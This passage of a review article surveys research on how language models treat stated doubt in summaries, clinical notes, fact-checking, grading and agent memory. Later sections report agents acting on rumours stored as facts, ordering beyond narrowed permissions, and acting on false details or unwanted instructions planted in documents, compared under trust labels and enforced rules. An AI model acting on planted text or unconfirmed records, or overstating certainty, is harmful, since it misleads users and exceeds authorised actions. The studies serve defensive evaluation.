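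Under their strict criteria, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as widening, although many readers would see no difference and scientists often write their own conclusions in the present tense. The researchers used the original text as the standard, following the norm of faithful reporting, and did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first with a simple request and then with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

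| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model here except Claude, and nearly doubled their odds across the whole study. The study compares this with how people think of something more when they try not to, but it did not test that explanation. The prompt also never mentioned scope, so a model could satisfy its wording by getting the numbers right.

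For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee had a better human comparison than Belem and colleagues, because doctors had already summarised the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for other doctors. The doctors' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the doctors' summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller than the difference in odds: if 30% of the doctors' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one. The doctors were also unusually careful writers, and the models would probably have compared better with press officers.

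Newer models mostly did worse than older ones in this study, but the newest dated from early 2025, so the trend is weak evidence about current models. Claude was the exception, as its summaries did not differ significantly in scope from the originals. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 later distorted certainty in three quarters of Belem and colleagues' news rewrites. The models and tasks differed, but a good record on scope does not guarantee that a model will preserve hedges.

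The studies report conflicting effects of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next word, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. In Belem and colleagues' tests, the same setting increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20%. The conflict may come from differences in the models tested and the errors measured. Given these results, developers can't assume that a low temperature makes summaries more faithful.

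### Clinical notes and news files

Hospital records often express degrees of doubt, and these affect what doctors do. A doctor might order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but prescribe antibiotics for "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) took 1,200 extracts and reports from hospital records and identified 9,184 items, each a medical finding with the words that showed its status. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model gpt-oss-120b then wrote a handover summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient.

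The models mentioned only 33 to 55% of the findings. Of those they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty for 34 to 46%, stated 38 to 45% as definite facts, and made 1 to 2% sound less certain. In all three models, patient versions were less faithful than handover summaries. Patient versions should be the more faithful ones, since patients are less able to check a definite statement against the evidence. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the best score to only 63%.

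These errors lean much more heavily towards certainty than those in Belem and colleagues' X-ray reports, where models changed the certainty of no more than 5% of sentences. Much of the gap probably arises because Belem and colleagues included every matched sentence, most of which expressed no doubt, while Du and colleagues counted only findings with a marker. It is fairer to compare the hesitant X-ray sentences that models paraphrased one at a time, 25 to 30% of which became more certain. That is still below 38 to 45%, but summarising a long record involves more cutting than paraphrasing one sentence.

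The clinical figures don't measure hedges alone, because more than a third of the items were confident denials such as "no pneumonia". Another weakness is that an automatic procedure picked out the items, and reviewers judged 82% of a sample correct. The omission rate matters too. A summary that leaves out "possible pneumonia" doesn't overstate the finding, but the next doctor won't know to look for it.

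In news and legal work, the most important marker is often the name of whoever made the claim. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, and asked questions a reporter might ask. The tools rarely invented names or figures. More often, they turned a senator's opinion from a hearing into an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, or wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying by whom, so the reader could tell it was someone's view but couldn't judge the source.

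Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM, which cites passages for its answers, and 40% for each of the others. These numbers are only a rough guide because the study used one annotator, one topic and few responses. They also cover every kind of unsupported statement, including false descriptions of a document's audience. Lost attributions were one of the two main patterns, but the study doesn't give a separate rate for them.

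Counting hedges before and after summarising can also mislead. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese medical videos lost conversational hedges, while formal ones became slightly more common. Counting only the formal hedges would have made the summaries look more cautious than the videos. Some of the losses may be harmless, since speakers also use conversational hedges to fill a pause or be polite.

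### Sources that already sound too sure

A faithful summary can still mislead if its source is overconfident. Models often see only the abstract of a research paper because the rest is behind a paywall. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The discussion was the most cautious of the three in six of the journals, and the exceptions covered the humanities and social sciences. A summary with $\delta = 0$ relative to the abstract would therefore still state the result more confidently than the discussion does. The ratings come from a single model and the journals from a single publisher, but the pattern is plausible because authors have more room for reservations in a discussion than in an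 abstract.

Abstracts themselves may be losing hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" stayed level. *SciZoom* describes this as consistent with authors using models that strip out caution. But models may have continued a trend that people started. Thelwall cites a study that found hedges becoming rarer in articles in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

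### When models add doubt

The clearest evidence that rewriting doesn't always make claims more certain comes from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT, and asked for revisions that would hold up under peer review. The models saw only the paragraph, not the rest of the paper. The researchers counted the claims that a revision weakened or limited to the tested settings, and those it retracted by explicitly denying what the original had asserted.

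GPT-4o softened 15% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.5 28%, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 12%. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9%, while every other model retracted 1% or less. The gap between recent GPT models and Claude Opus 5.5 was wider in another test, where each model wrote a peer review of the authors' paragraph and then revised the paragraph in response. After one round, three recent GPT models had retracted 11 to 25% of the claims and Claude Opus 5.5 had retracted 1.2%. One revision replaced the claim that the authors' network "has better stability properties" with "we therefore do not claim that the proposed formulation has better stability properties".

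Whether the models added unsupported reservations depended mostly on how the request was worded. When asked only to polish a paragraph, no model added more unsupported reservations than the originals contained. When asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns, even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 added some. Asking for scientific accuracy had a similar but usually weaker effect. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite, with requests for accuracy leading to broader claims. Their models were older and were summarising, whereas these models were revising an argument, and the word "accurate" may have led them to look for faults. Because asking for accuracy can make claims either broader or more hedged, developers should test the instruction on the model and task they intend to use.

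These results are compatible with Belem and colleagues' findings on paraphrasing, because Liao and colleagues' main measures record doubt that models add. A revision that changed "may" to "does" would not show up in them. Together, the studies suggest that whether models make claims too firm or too weak depends strongly on the task. Newspaper style tends to make claims firmer, while the prospect of criticism makes them weaker, especially in recent GPT models.

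Some of the added doubt was warranted. Two doctoral students checked GPT-6 Astra's treatment of 58 claims against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary, and neither thought it had retracted any claim that both considered well supported. The extra reservations were less useful. Of 60 that the students examined, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong. A revision that corrects an author's overstatement may improve a paper, but it doesn't faithfully report what the author claimed.

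When Liao and colleagues removed only the unsupported reservations from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by an average of 0.82 points out of 10, although part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the cuts. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's revisions for reviewers harder to read than its polished versions, and thought the authors sounded less certain in them. An author who chose between drafts by their AI review scores would tend to pick the one with more unnecessary reservations.

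## Do models respect hedges when they check facts?

An automated fact-checker takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. *FEVER* (2018), a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, uses three verdicts: "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info". A hedge can appear in the claim or in the evidence, and the right verdict depends on where it appears. The examples in the table use an invented drug.

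| Evidence | Claim | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "X causes headaches." | "X causes headaches." | Supported |
| "X may cause headaches." | "X causes headaches." | Not enough information |
| "X causes headaches." | "X may cause headaches." | Supported |
| "X does not cause headaches." | "X may cause headaches." | Refuted |

Evidence that X *may* cause headaches doesn't establish that X causes them, but evidence that X *does* cause headaches supports the claim that it may. A model that ignored hedges would answer "supported" in both cases and get the first wrong. A model that took any hedge as a sign of doubt would answer "not enough information" in both cases and get the second wrong. A test therefore needs both cases to detect both habits.

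### What the standard datasets do with hedges

*FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset that adds Wikipedia's tables to the evidence, mostly keeps hedges out. Its guidelines tell claim writers to avoid "might be", "may be" and "could be", and they exclude sentences with "probably", "likely" or "might" from the evidence. This makes the labels more consistent, but a model could get a perfect score without handling a hedge. *FEVER* asked annotators whether the chosen sentences gave "strong reason to believe" the claim, so each annotator had to decide whether "probably" was strong enough.

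Other datasets treat hedged evidence differently. *AVeriTeC* (2023), which uses claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated, lets annotators choose "refuted" when the evidence makes a claim unlikely without being conclusive. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese medical dataset, has a "partially supported" verdict for evidence that supports a claim "with uncertainties", and an "uncertain" verdict for related evidence that neither supports nor refutes it. "X may cause headaches" therefore doesn't count as evidence under the *FEVEROUS* rules but probably counts as partial support in *MedFact*, so a model that learned one set of rules would lose marks under the other.

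Some datasets can't be used to tell how a model interpreted a hedge. *HoVer* (2020) contains claims that can require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. Trained annotators could not choose consistently between "refuted" and "not enough information", so the dataset has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". A model that finds the evidence weak and a model that reads it as denying the claim would therefore both answer "not supported".

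### Withholding a verdict

A model that respects hedged evidence must sometimes leave a claim undecided. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 300 claims from *AVeriTeC*, each with its own evidence mixed with passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on 156. The larger models seem over-cautious, since they declined to decide far more often but were no more accurate when they did decide.

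The researchers then removed the relevant evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The models and a more elaborate system with several roles still reached a verdict on 7 to 14% of the claims. Some of those verdicts may have come from memory, so they may not all be errors. The experiment also did not test whether models recognise that a relevant passage is too tentative to support a verdict, which is harder than recognising that a passage is unrelated.

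Systems that search for their own evidence seem to have the opposite problem. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in the second public competition based on *AVeriTeC*, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

Models can also judge a claim "refuted" when the evidence simply doesn't mention it. The prompt for *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopaedia articles written by a model, includes a rule against this. Without the rule, the checking model made this mistake and overcounted false claims.

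Deciding when to withhold a verdict is harder when the evidence is about a claim's source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes cases where the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site. The dataset labelled these claims "refuted", but the model withheld a verdict because the passages had no information about the event itself. The paper treats this as a matter of labelling policy. A satirical article has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the claim remains about as probable as before. "Refuted" is then reasonable for an outlandish story, and "not enough information" for a plausible one.

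*CoVer* (2026), a fact-checking system for conflicting evidence, gives a low informativeness score to repeated rumours and to text that only reports that a claim exists. Otherwise, it could count ten pages containing "X reportedly causes headaches" as ten pieces of evidence that X causes headaches.

### Weighing evidence or following its stance?

Two studies from the University of Waterloo suggest that models are influenced more by which side a document takes than by how good it is. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether medical treatments work, using 27 general health questions and 22 about COVID-19. They used web pages that human assessors had labelled as helpful or harmful, along with misleading pages written by a language model. Some of the generated pages reversed the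 facts in a helpful page, while others argued for the wrong answer from scratch. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to neutrally worded questions when the prompt contained at most one page.

| Page in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 81.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Helpful | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 94.8 |
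| Harmful, from the web | 37.7 | 43.4 | 70.3 | 80.2 |
| Helpful page with facts reversed | 34.5 | 37.1 | 78.8 | 82.9 |
| Written from scratch to mislead | 4.4 | 2.6 | 19.2 | 31.1 |

The figures for answers given without a page are rough, because each is based on only 22 or 27 answers, but the drops are far too large to be explained by the small samples. GPT-4.1 lost nearly all its accuracy on general health questions when it was given one invented page. The models did better on COVID-19, perhaps because developers had trained them to resist misinformation about it.

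Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the pages written from scratch were the most damaging because they were more fluent and sounded more confident. If so, hedging those pages should make them less damaging, but the researchers did not vary how certain the pages sounded.

Adding a helpful page gave only partial protection. When the user's wording favoured the truth, GPT-4.1 answered 1.7% of general health questions correctly if given one invented page. Adding one helpful page raised this to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the pages. When the prompt contained ten passages, the majority largely determined the answer. Accuracy was only 4.35% with eight invented passages and two helpful ones, but often 100% with eight helpful passages and two misleading ones.

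*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (Amirshahi, 2026), a master's thesis, extends this work to explicit fact-checking. Five models checked both scientific claims about COVID-19 and rumours collected by journalists. They often reversed their verdicts when the evidence switched between supporting and refuting a claim, and had trouble reaching stable verdicts when documents conflicted. The order of the documents also affected the verdicts, though it had made little difference with the health questions. Amirshahi concludes that models tend to reproduce the stance of the evidence without assessing its credibility.

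The reversals alone are weak support for that conclusion. If the task is to judge a claim against the supplied evidence, a model should reverse its verdict when the evidence reverses. The health questions are stronger evidence because the models were asked what was true and had mostly known the answer. A cleaner test would keep a document's stance fixed and vary its strength, for example by changing "causes" to "may cause". A model that follows only stance would give the same verdict for both.

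*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models weigh the strength of evidence. The study used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, whose authors rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open models had to choose the right rating. Some prompts contained only the claim, while others added, step by step, a summary of the evidence, the remaining research gaps and the assessment authors' explanation of their confidence.

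More context generally helped when the question was neutral. When a user disputed the right rating, adding the research gaps made some models, including ones from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, more likely to give in. This was partly reasonable, because about three quarters of the claims were rated high or very high, and for those the user argued for "low", so the gaps gave the user's position some support. Giving in is harder to justify when the prompt also includes the authors' explanation, which states their confidence in standard terms. Yet even with that explanation, Mistral 7B chose the right rating only 58.6% of the time when the user cited experts who disagreed.

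### Hedging a false claim

Hedges in the claim matter because, if adding "may" were enough to get misinformation past a fact-checker, anyone could do it. In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) tested this by taking false statements about the climate that a model had correctly called false, rewriting each in six uncertain forms, and asking the model again. The models had no documents to consult. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often they stopped calling the statement false.

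| Form of uncertainty | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility ("may") | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Probability ("could") | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Condition ("if… then") | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| Belief ("it is believed") | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| Question ("isn't it") | 16% | 15% | 16% |
| Vague source | 20% | 18% | 24% |

Overall, about a quarter of the verdicts changed. Only the belief form differed significantly from the others. Changing the verdict is often correct for that form, since "some people believe the Earth is flat" is true. "The Earth may be flat" should still be judged false, because the evidence rules it out. The models' behaviour was partly sensible, but they should have distinguished more sharply between these two kinds of statement.

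The figure of a quarter probably overstates the effect of the hedges. Van de Sande and colleagues started only with statements that the model had labelled false, so any inconsistency in its answers could only reduce the number labelled false. They did not test a rewording without a hedge for comparison. They also counted every reply other than "false" as a change, including replies that only repeated the statement. The prompt asked for "true" or "false", so the model had no proper way to answer that a hedged statement was undecidable.

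The researchers chose not to define a correct verdict. A fact-checker that ignores hedges may flag people who are only discussing a false claim, while one that always accepts hedges is easy to evade.

### "I believe that…"

Models can also fail when they have to report a user's belief instead of checking it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called KaBLE, which includes questions of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. The published version, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (November 2025), covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. When the belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did better when the belief was somebody else's, scoring 80.7% on third-person tasks and 54.4%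 on first-person ones on the leaderboard for *Belief in the Machine*.

The gap in models' accuracy between true and false statements depends on the user's phrasing, but it doesn't simply grow or shrink with the certainty the user expresses. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, tested ten open models on the same question with 18 different phrases. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false statements than for true ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain", although these phrases express opposite degrees of confidence. With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements.

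The models often fact-checked without being asked. In a sample of their written reasoning, they mainly checked whether the statement was true in 43% of responses. On false statements, 25.1% of those responses were right, compared with 75.8% of the rest. An instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over four phrases such as "I believe" and "I think", while an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The models could therefore separate the belief from the fact, but often judged the fact when the question was about the belief. Forbidding fact-checking everywhere would be a poor remedy because it could also suppress corrections that users need.

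### When a checker should ignore a hedge

A hedge matters less when the checker has better evidence. Suppose the checker starts at a probability of 0.5 and returns "supported" only above 0.9. With the invented likelihood ratios from earlier, 3 for a hedged report and 20 for a flat one, "X may cause headaches" raises the probability to 0.75, which isn't enough. If an independent trial report also states flatly that X causes headaches, the odds become 60 to 1 and the probability 0.98. Removing the hedge from the first report would raise the probability only to 0.998, so the verdict should be the same either way.

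The model's own knowledge may also be the better evidence, as with the opening date of the Harbour Bridge. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) proposes testing for this by recording whether a model was right, and how confident it was, before it read the retrieved evidence. The test then measures whether the model resists that evidence, revises its view or accepts the evidence too readily.

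The clearest case is grading, where developers often use one model to compare another's answers with a reference answer. If the reference is "Rick", the answer "I'm not sure, but it's Rick" is correct regardless of the hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added hedges to answers that people had already judged. The table shows how often each grader accepted 844 correct answers written by GPT-4.

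| Grader | No marker | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%, on answers from Microsoft's New Bing. The accuracy of human graders, who judged a mixed sample of correct and incorrect answers, barely changed, from 87.3% without markers to 87.0% with hedges. Expressions of certainty affected most of the models much less than hedges did. Changing the prompt helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

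Hedges can reverse a comparison between models. When Llama 3 70B graded answers without a reference answer, it preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time once GPT-4o's answers contained hedges. Some preference for confident answers is defensible, since a confident right answer is more useful than a hesitant one, but this preference was strong enough that the grader usually chose the weaker model's answers. Training a model on such grades would teach it to leave out its doubts.

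## What happens to stated doubt in the memory and handoffs of AI agents?

When an agent with long-term memory receives a remark, a language model rewrites it as a stored fact, a search retrieves that fact in a later session, and the agent acts on it. By then the agent usually cannot see the original conversation, so it can use only the markers of uncertainty that the rewriting kept.

### How a rumour becomes a fact

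Kwon tested the memory product Zep with rumours about twelve people, such as "Rumor has it Alice was promoted to admin." Zep stores facts as links in a graph and revises them when new information arrives. It stored 11 of the 12 rumoured promotions as fact. It also dropped the attribution from all twelve claims that had one, but it never turned "probably an admin" into a definite statement. Zep keeps the original wording beside the new fact, so a developer could still find it, but an agent that reads only the new fact won't see the doubt or attribution that Zep dropped.

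Losing the words that express doubt can change what an agent does. Most of the models in Kwon's study granted no access based on a claim marked "rumor has it", but accepted the same claim when it was stated as fact.

The search step leaves hedges intact but doesn't draw attention to them. Memory products often search by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Kwon measured how similar the embeddings of various sentences were to that of "Alice's clearance is admin", on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. A confident paraphrase scored 0.90, a version with "probably" 0.91 and one with "reportedly" 0.92, so a search would rank the hedged and flat versions about equally. The embeddings did contain the difference, since a simple classifier separated hedged sentences from flat ones perfectly. Zep lost the hedge when a model rewrote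 the remark.

### What mem0 and LangMem keep

Kwon's main experiment compared the memory products mem0 and LangMem with a store that keeps each message word for word. Both products turned every test remark into what Kwon calls a confident fact, and the verbatim store never did.

This result is weaker evidence about hedges than it appears, because most of the remarks were not hedged. One was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday", and another included "Alice made admin last Friday". From the second, mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", which is hardly more certain than the original but omits that a user had mentioned it casually. The scoring also favoured the verbatim store. A record counted as a confident fact if it contained the claim without an attribution such as "said", "noted" or "user:", and the verbatim store put "user:" before every message. The experiment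 shows that the two products drop provenance. Kwon's test of Zep is better evidence on hedges and hearsay, because its remarks contained them.

Keeping the original message helped some agents more than others. With no further warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted no requests when it read the verbatim record. The other four models wrongly granted 72% of requests, the same rate as with mem0's version. The table shows the rate of wrong grants after Kwon added an "unverified" tag to the record.

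| Model | mem0 | LangMem | Verbatim store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.72 |

For four of the models, the tag worked much better beside the user's own words than beside a rewritten fact. For Qwen, it worked better beside the rewritten fact. Kwon describes Qwen as ignoring such cues altogether, but that doesn't explain why the tag halved its wrong grants with mem0. Each figure covers only 50 decisions about one fictional employee.

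Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, found a similar pattern with different memory systems. Spencer planted dubious third-party claims in the e-mails and chats of fictional users, then asked 14 questions about the claims, three times each. A memory graph that recorded the claims as claims and named who made them produced no unsupported assertions in its 42 answers, and neither did a raw transcript. Systems that had recorded the claims as facts failed on some of the questions.

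After nine weeks of history, reading the whole raw transcript used about twice as much input per question as Spencer's layered memory system, and neither was clearly more accurate. A developer can preserve doubt without keeping every word, but the shorter records have to name whoever made the claim.

### Instructions for writing memories

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how well models preserve a claim's source when they write memories. They built 350 pairs of customer-service conversations. In one pair, the user says "My home city is Asterhaven" in the first conversation. In the second, the same claim appears only in a tool's output, attributed to "a third-party report", and the user never confirms it. A good memory of the second conversation should make clear that the claim did not come from the user.

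Seven models each wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, five of them adapted from memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least one unconfirmed claim as though it had better backing than it did. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the unconfirmed claims. Overall, the models left out 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, stored 8.2% with their source, and stored 17.8% without it. So when a model kept an unconfirmed claim, it dropped the source about two-thirds of the time.

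The instructions made a considerable difference. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the model dropped the source of a claim it kept.

| Instructions | What they ask for | Kept claims that lost their source |
|---|---|---|
| LangMem | Caveats on uncertain or reported information | 47% |
| Mem0 additive | Correct attribution and preserved qualifiers | 50% |
| Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep | No commentary on confidence | 72% |
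| Letta | Narrow, factual wording | 73% |
| Neutral control | Nothing about sources | 85% |
| Mem0 classic | Useful personal information | 95% |
| Mem0-inspired baseline | No provenance metadata | 96% |

Instructions to preserve qualifications were associated with fewer losses but still failed about half the time. These instructions also differed in other ways, such as how much the model was told to store, so Zhan and colleagues ran a more controlled test in which they marked the claim to be stored. In this test, models stored 55.8% of all unconfirmed claims without their source. When the researchers also told the models to distinguish what the user had said from suggestions, reports and uncertain statements, the figure fell to 9.9%, and the models kept almost as many claims as before. The instruction worked far better for some models than for others. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the source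 of 0.6% of the claims, while GPT-5.4 mini lost the source of 29.7%.

LangMem failed every time in Kwon's experiment, but its adapted instructions failed only 47% of the time in Zhan and colleagues' study. The two studies count different things as failures. Kwon's remarks about Alice came from a user, and Zhan and colleagues treat anything a user states directly as authorised, so by their standard it would have been correct to store those remarks as flat facts.

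### Remarks that were true once

A memory can mislead an agent even when the original speaker was right, because the facts may change later. Kwon wrote longer conversations in which somebody mentioned Alice's promotion early on, followed by unrelated talk. When a later message in the same conversation reversed the promotion, mem0 and LangMem updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the reversal happened somewhere the memory system had no access to, both products kept the promotion as a current fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

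A memory system can't record a correction it never receives, but it can help a later reader judge how old a fact is. Mem0's record dated Alice's promotion to "around June 19, 2026", so an agent could have worked out how old the information was. Kwon's claim that the stored facts carried no trace of their age is therefore not quite right for mem0. LangMem stored "Alice was promoted to admin last week", which becomes more misleading with time, because a reader six months later would take the promotion to be recent.

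Frequent memory updates create further errors. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) studies records of who may do what in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. In one case, a manager lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a supplier, then narrows the permission to lunches only. Later, an accounting record with no authority over permissions lists the supplier under "lunches and reception refreshments". The model that writes the memory adds refreshments to the permission, and another model, which sees only the memory, orders $6,000 of refreshments.

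Agents carried out 0.8% of the requests they should have refused when a model wrote their structured memory from the whole history at once, and 27.7% when it updated the memory piece by piece without seeing the earlier history again. When a structured memory wrongly showed a permission, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory and changed nothing else, agents acted as if they had the permission in one of 390 trials. Because the agents were already following their records, making them more obedient would not have helped.

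Agents' own logs added to the problem. When Cerruti and colleagues fed lines recording the agent's earlier decisions back into the history, the memory writers created 171 permission records that cited only those lines, compared with four when neutral notices replaced the lines. An agent that had placed an order could then treat the order as evidence that it had permission to place it. But the main effect was that agents refused more legitimate requests, while wrong actions rose by less than three percentage points.

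Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three additions cut the rate of wrong actions to 4.3%, although the writer had to read up to three times as much text. This benefit was easily lost. In a small test on purchasing, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild.

### Better records, distrust and a second source

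Kwon tried three remedies, starting with a change to the instructions for writing memories. The default version asked for short statements "that a later agent can rely on". The revised version told the model to keep hedges and attributions such as "probably" or "a user mentioned", and not to turn a tentative claim into a settled fact. When the information was hedged hearsay, the change cut the rate of wrong grants from 0.45 to 0.10 and raised the rate of escalations from 0.35 to 0.70.

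Wrong grants fell by exactly as much as escalations rose, so the agents were passing more requests to a human, not getting better at working out Alice's clearance. That is reasonable when the only evidence is a rumour. The revised instructions did not make the agents over-cautious about firm statements, which they still stored without hedges and acted on without escalating. But accurate wording can't protect against somebody who lies confidently.

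The second remedy was to order the agent to distrust its memory. As described earlier, this made every model escalate every request, even when the record was true. Much of this is explained by the wording. In the expenses version, agents were told that the recorded budget was unreliable and that they should escalate if a decision depended on it. Every decision did, so agents that escalated everything were following the instruction. A developer could use such an order to stop agents from deciding requests themselves in an emergency, but it gives them no way to tell good records from bad ones.

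The third was to supply a second source, the staff directory described earlier. With it, the three models tested stopped wrongly granting requests, and they still granted legitimate ones. It caused no escalations. Kwon reports that the models also followed the directory when the memory was worded as plain fact, so the improvement came from the extra information and not from the warning. But the directory was always right, and a second record copied from the same remark helps much less because it adds no independent evidence.

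### Labels shown to a model and rules enforced by software

A developer can give each memory a trust label and either leave the model to interpret it or have ordinary software outside the model read it and block certain actions. Motwani compared the two approaches in *Ask, Forget, Repair* in November 2026.

Six recent models acted as an office assistant over 60 simulated sessions. They handled payments, billing contacts and usage reports for twenty invented companies, and stored notes about details such as account numbers. Some of these details came from the user and others from outside documents. Motwani planted false details or unwanted instructions in some of the documents. Labels marked the user's statements as trusted and anything from a document as untrusted. The table shows the percentage of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

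| Model | No labels | Labels shown | Rules enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93 | 67 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Showing the labels was almost enough to stop four of the models from acting on untrusted notes. Haiku's improvement is too small to support much of a conclusion, because it had stored only 6% of the planted items. Llama and Terra still acted on many untrusted notes despite seeing the label.

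The models could tell trusted entries from untrusted ones. In all 990 cases where a model saw both kinds and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. The models differed when they had only an untrusted entry and were asked to do something with outside consequences, such as making a payment. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used the entry, while Luna relied on it about 10% of the time, Terra 68% and Llama more than 99%. In the experiments on provenance labels, models also took more notice of a source when they had an alternative.

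Sonnet also treated untrusted entries differently depending on the stakes. It never used one for an action, but it did in 74 of 156 requests to prepare a draft. This difference is consistent with applying a decision threshold, since the user can correct a draft payment sheet before any money moves. Gemini did not use untrusted entries even for drafts.

Under the enforced rules, software prevented untrusted entries from triggering actions unless the user confirmed them. When the model proposed to use such an entry, the software showed the user the value and its source. Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from the simulated user, who approved one bad request in ten. When Motwani had the user approve half of them, Llama's rate rose to 15%. Enforcement therefore moves part of the responsibility from the model to a person, who may confirm a request without reading the warning.

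These percentages come from simple planted items that were not adapted to the defence, and the software identified the topic of every note correctly. Attackers who design their text to get past labels would probably do better. The results are better evidence about the difference between showing a label and enforcing it than about which model is safest.

### Why some labels work better than others

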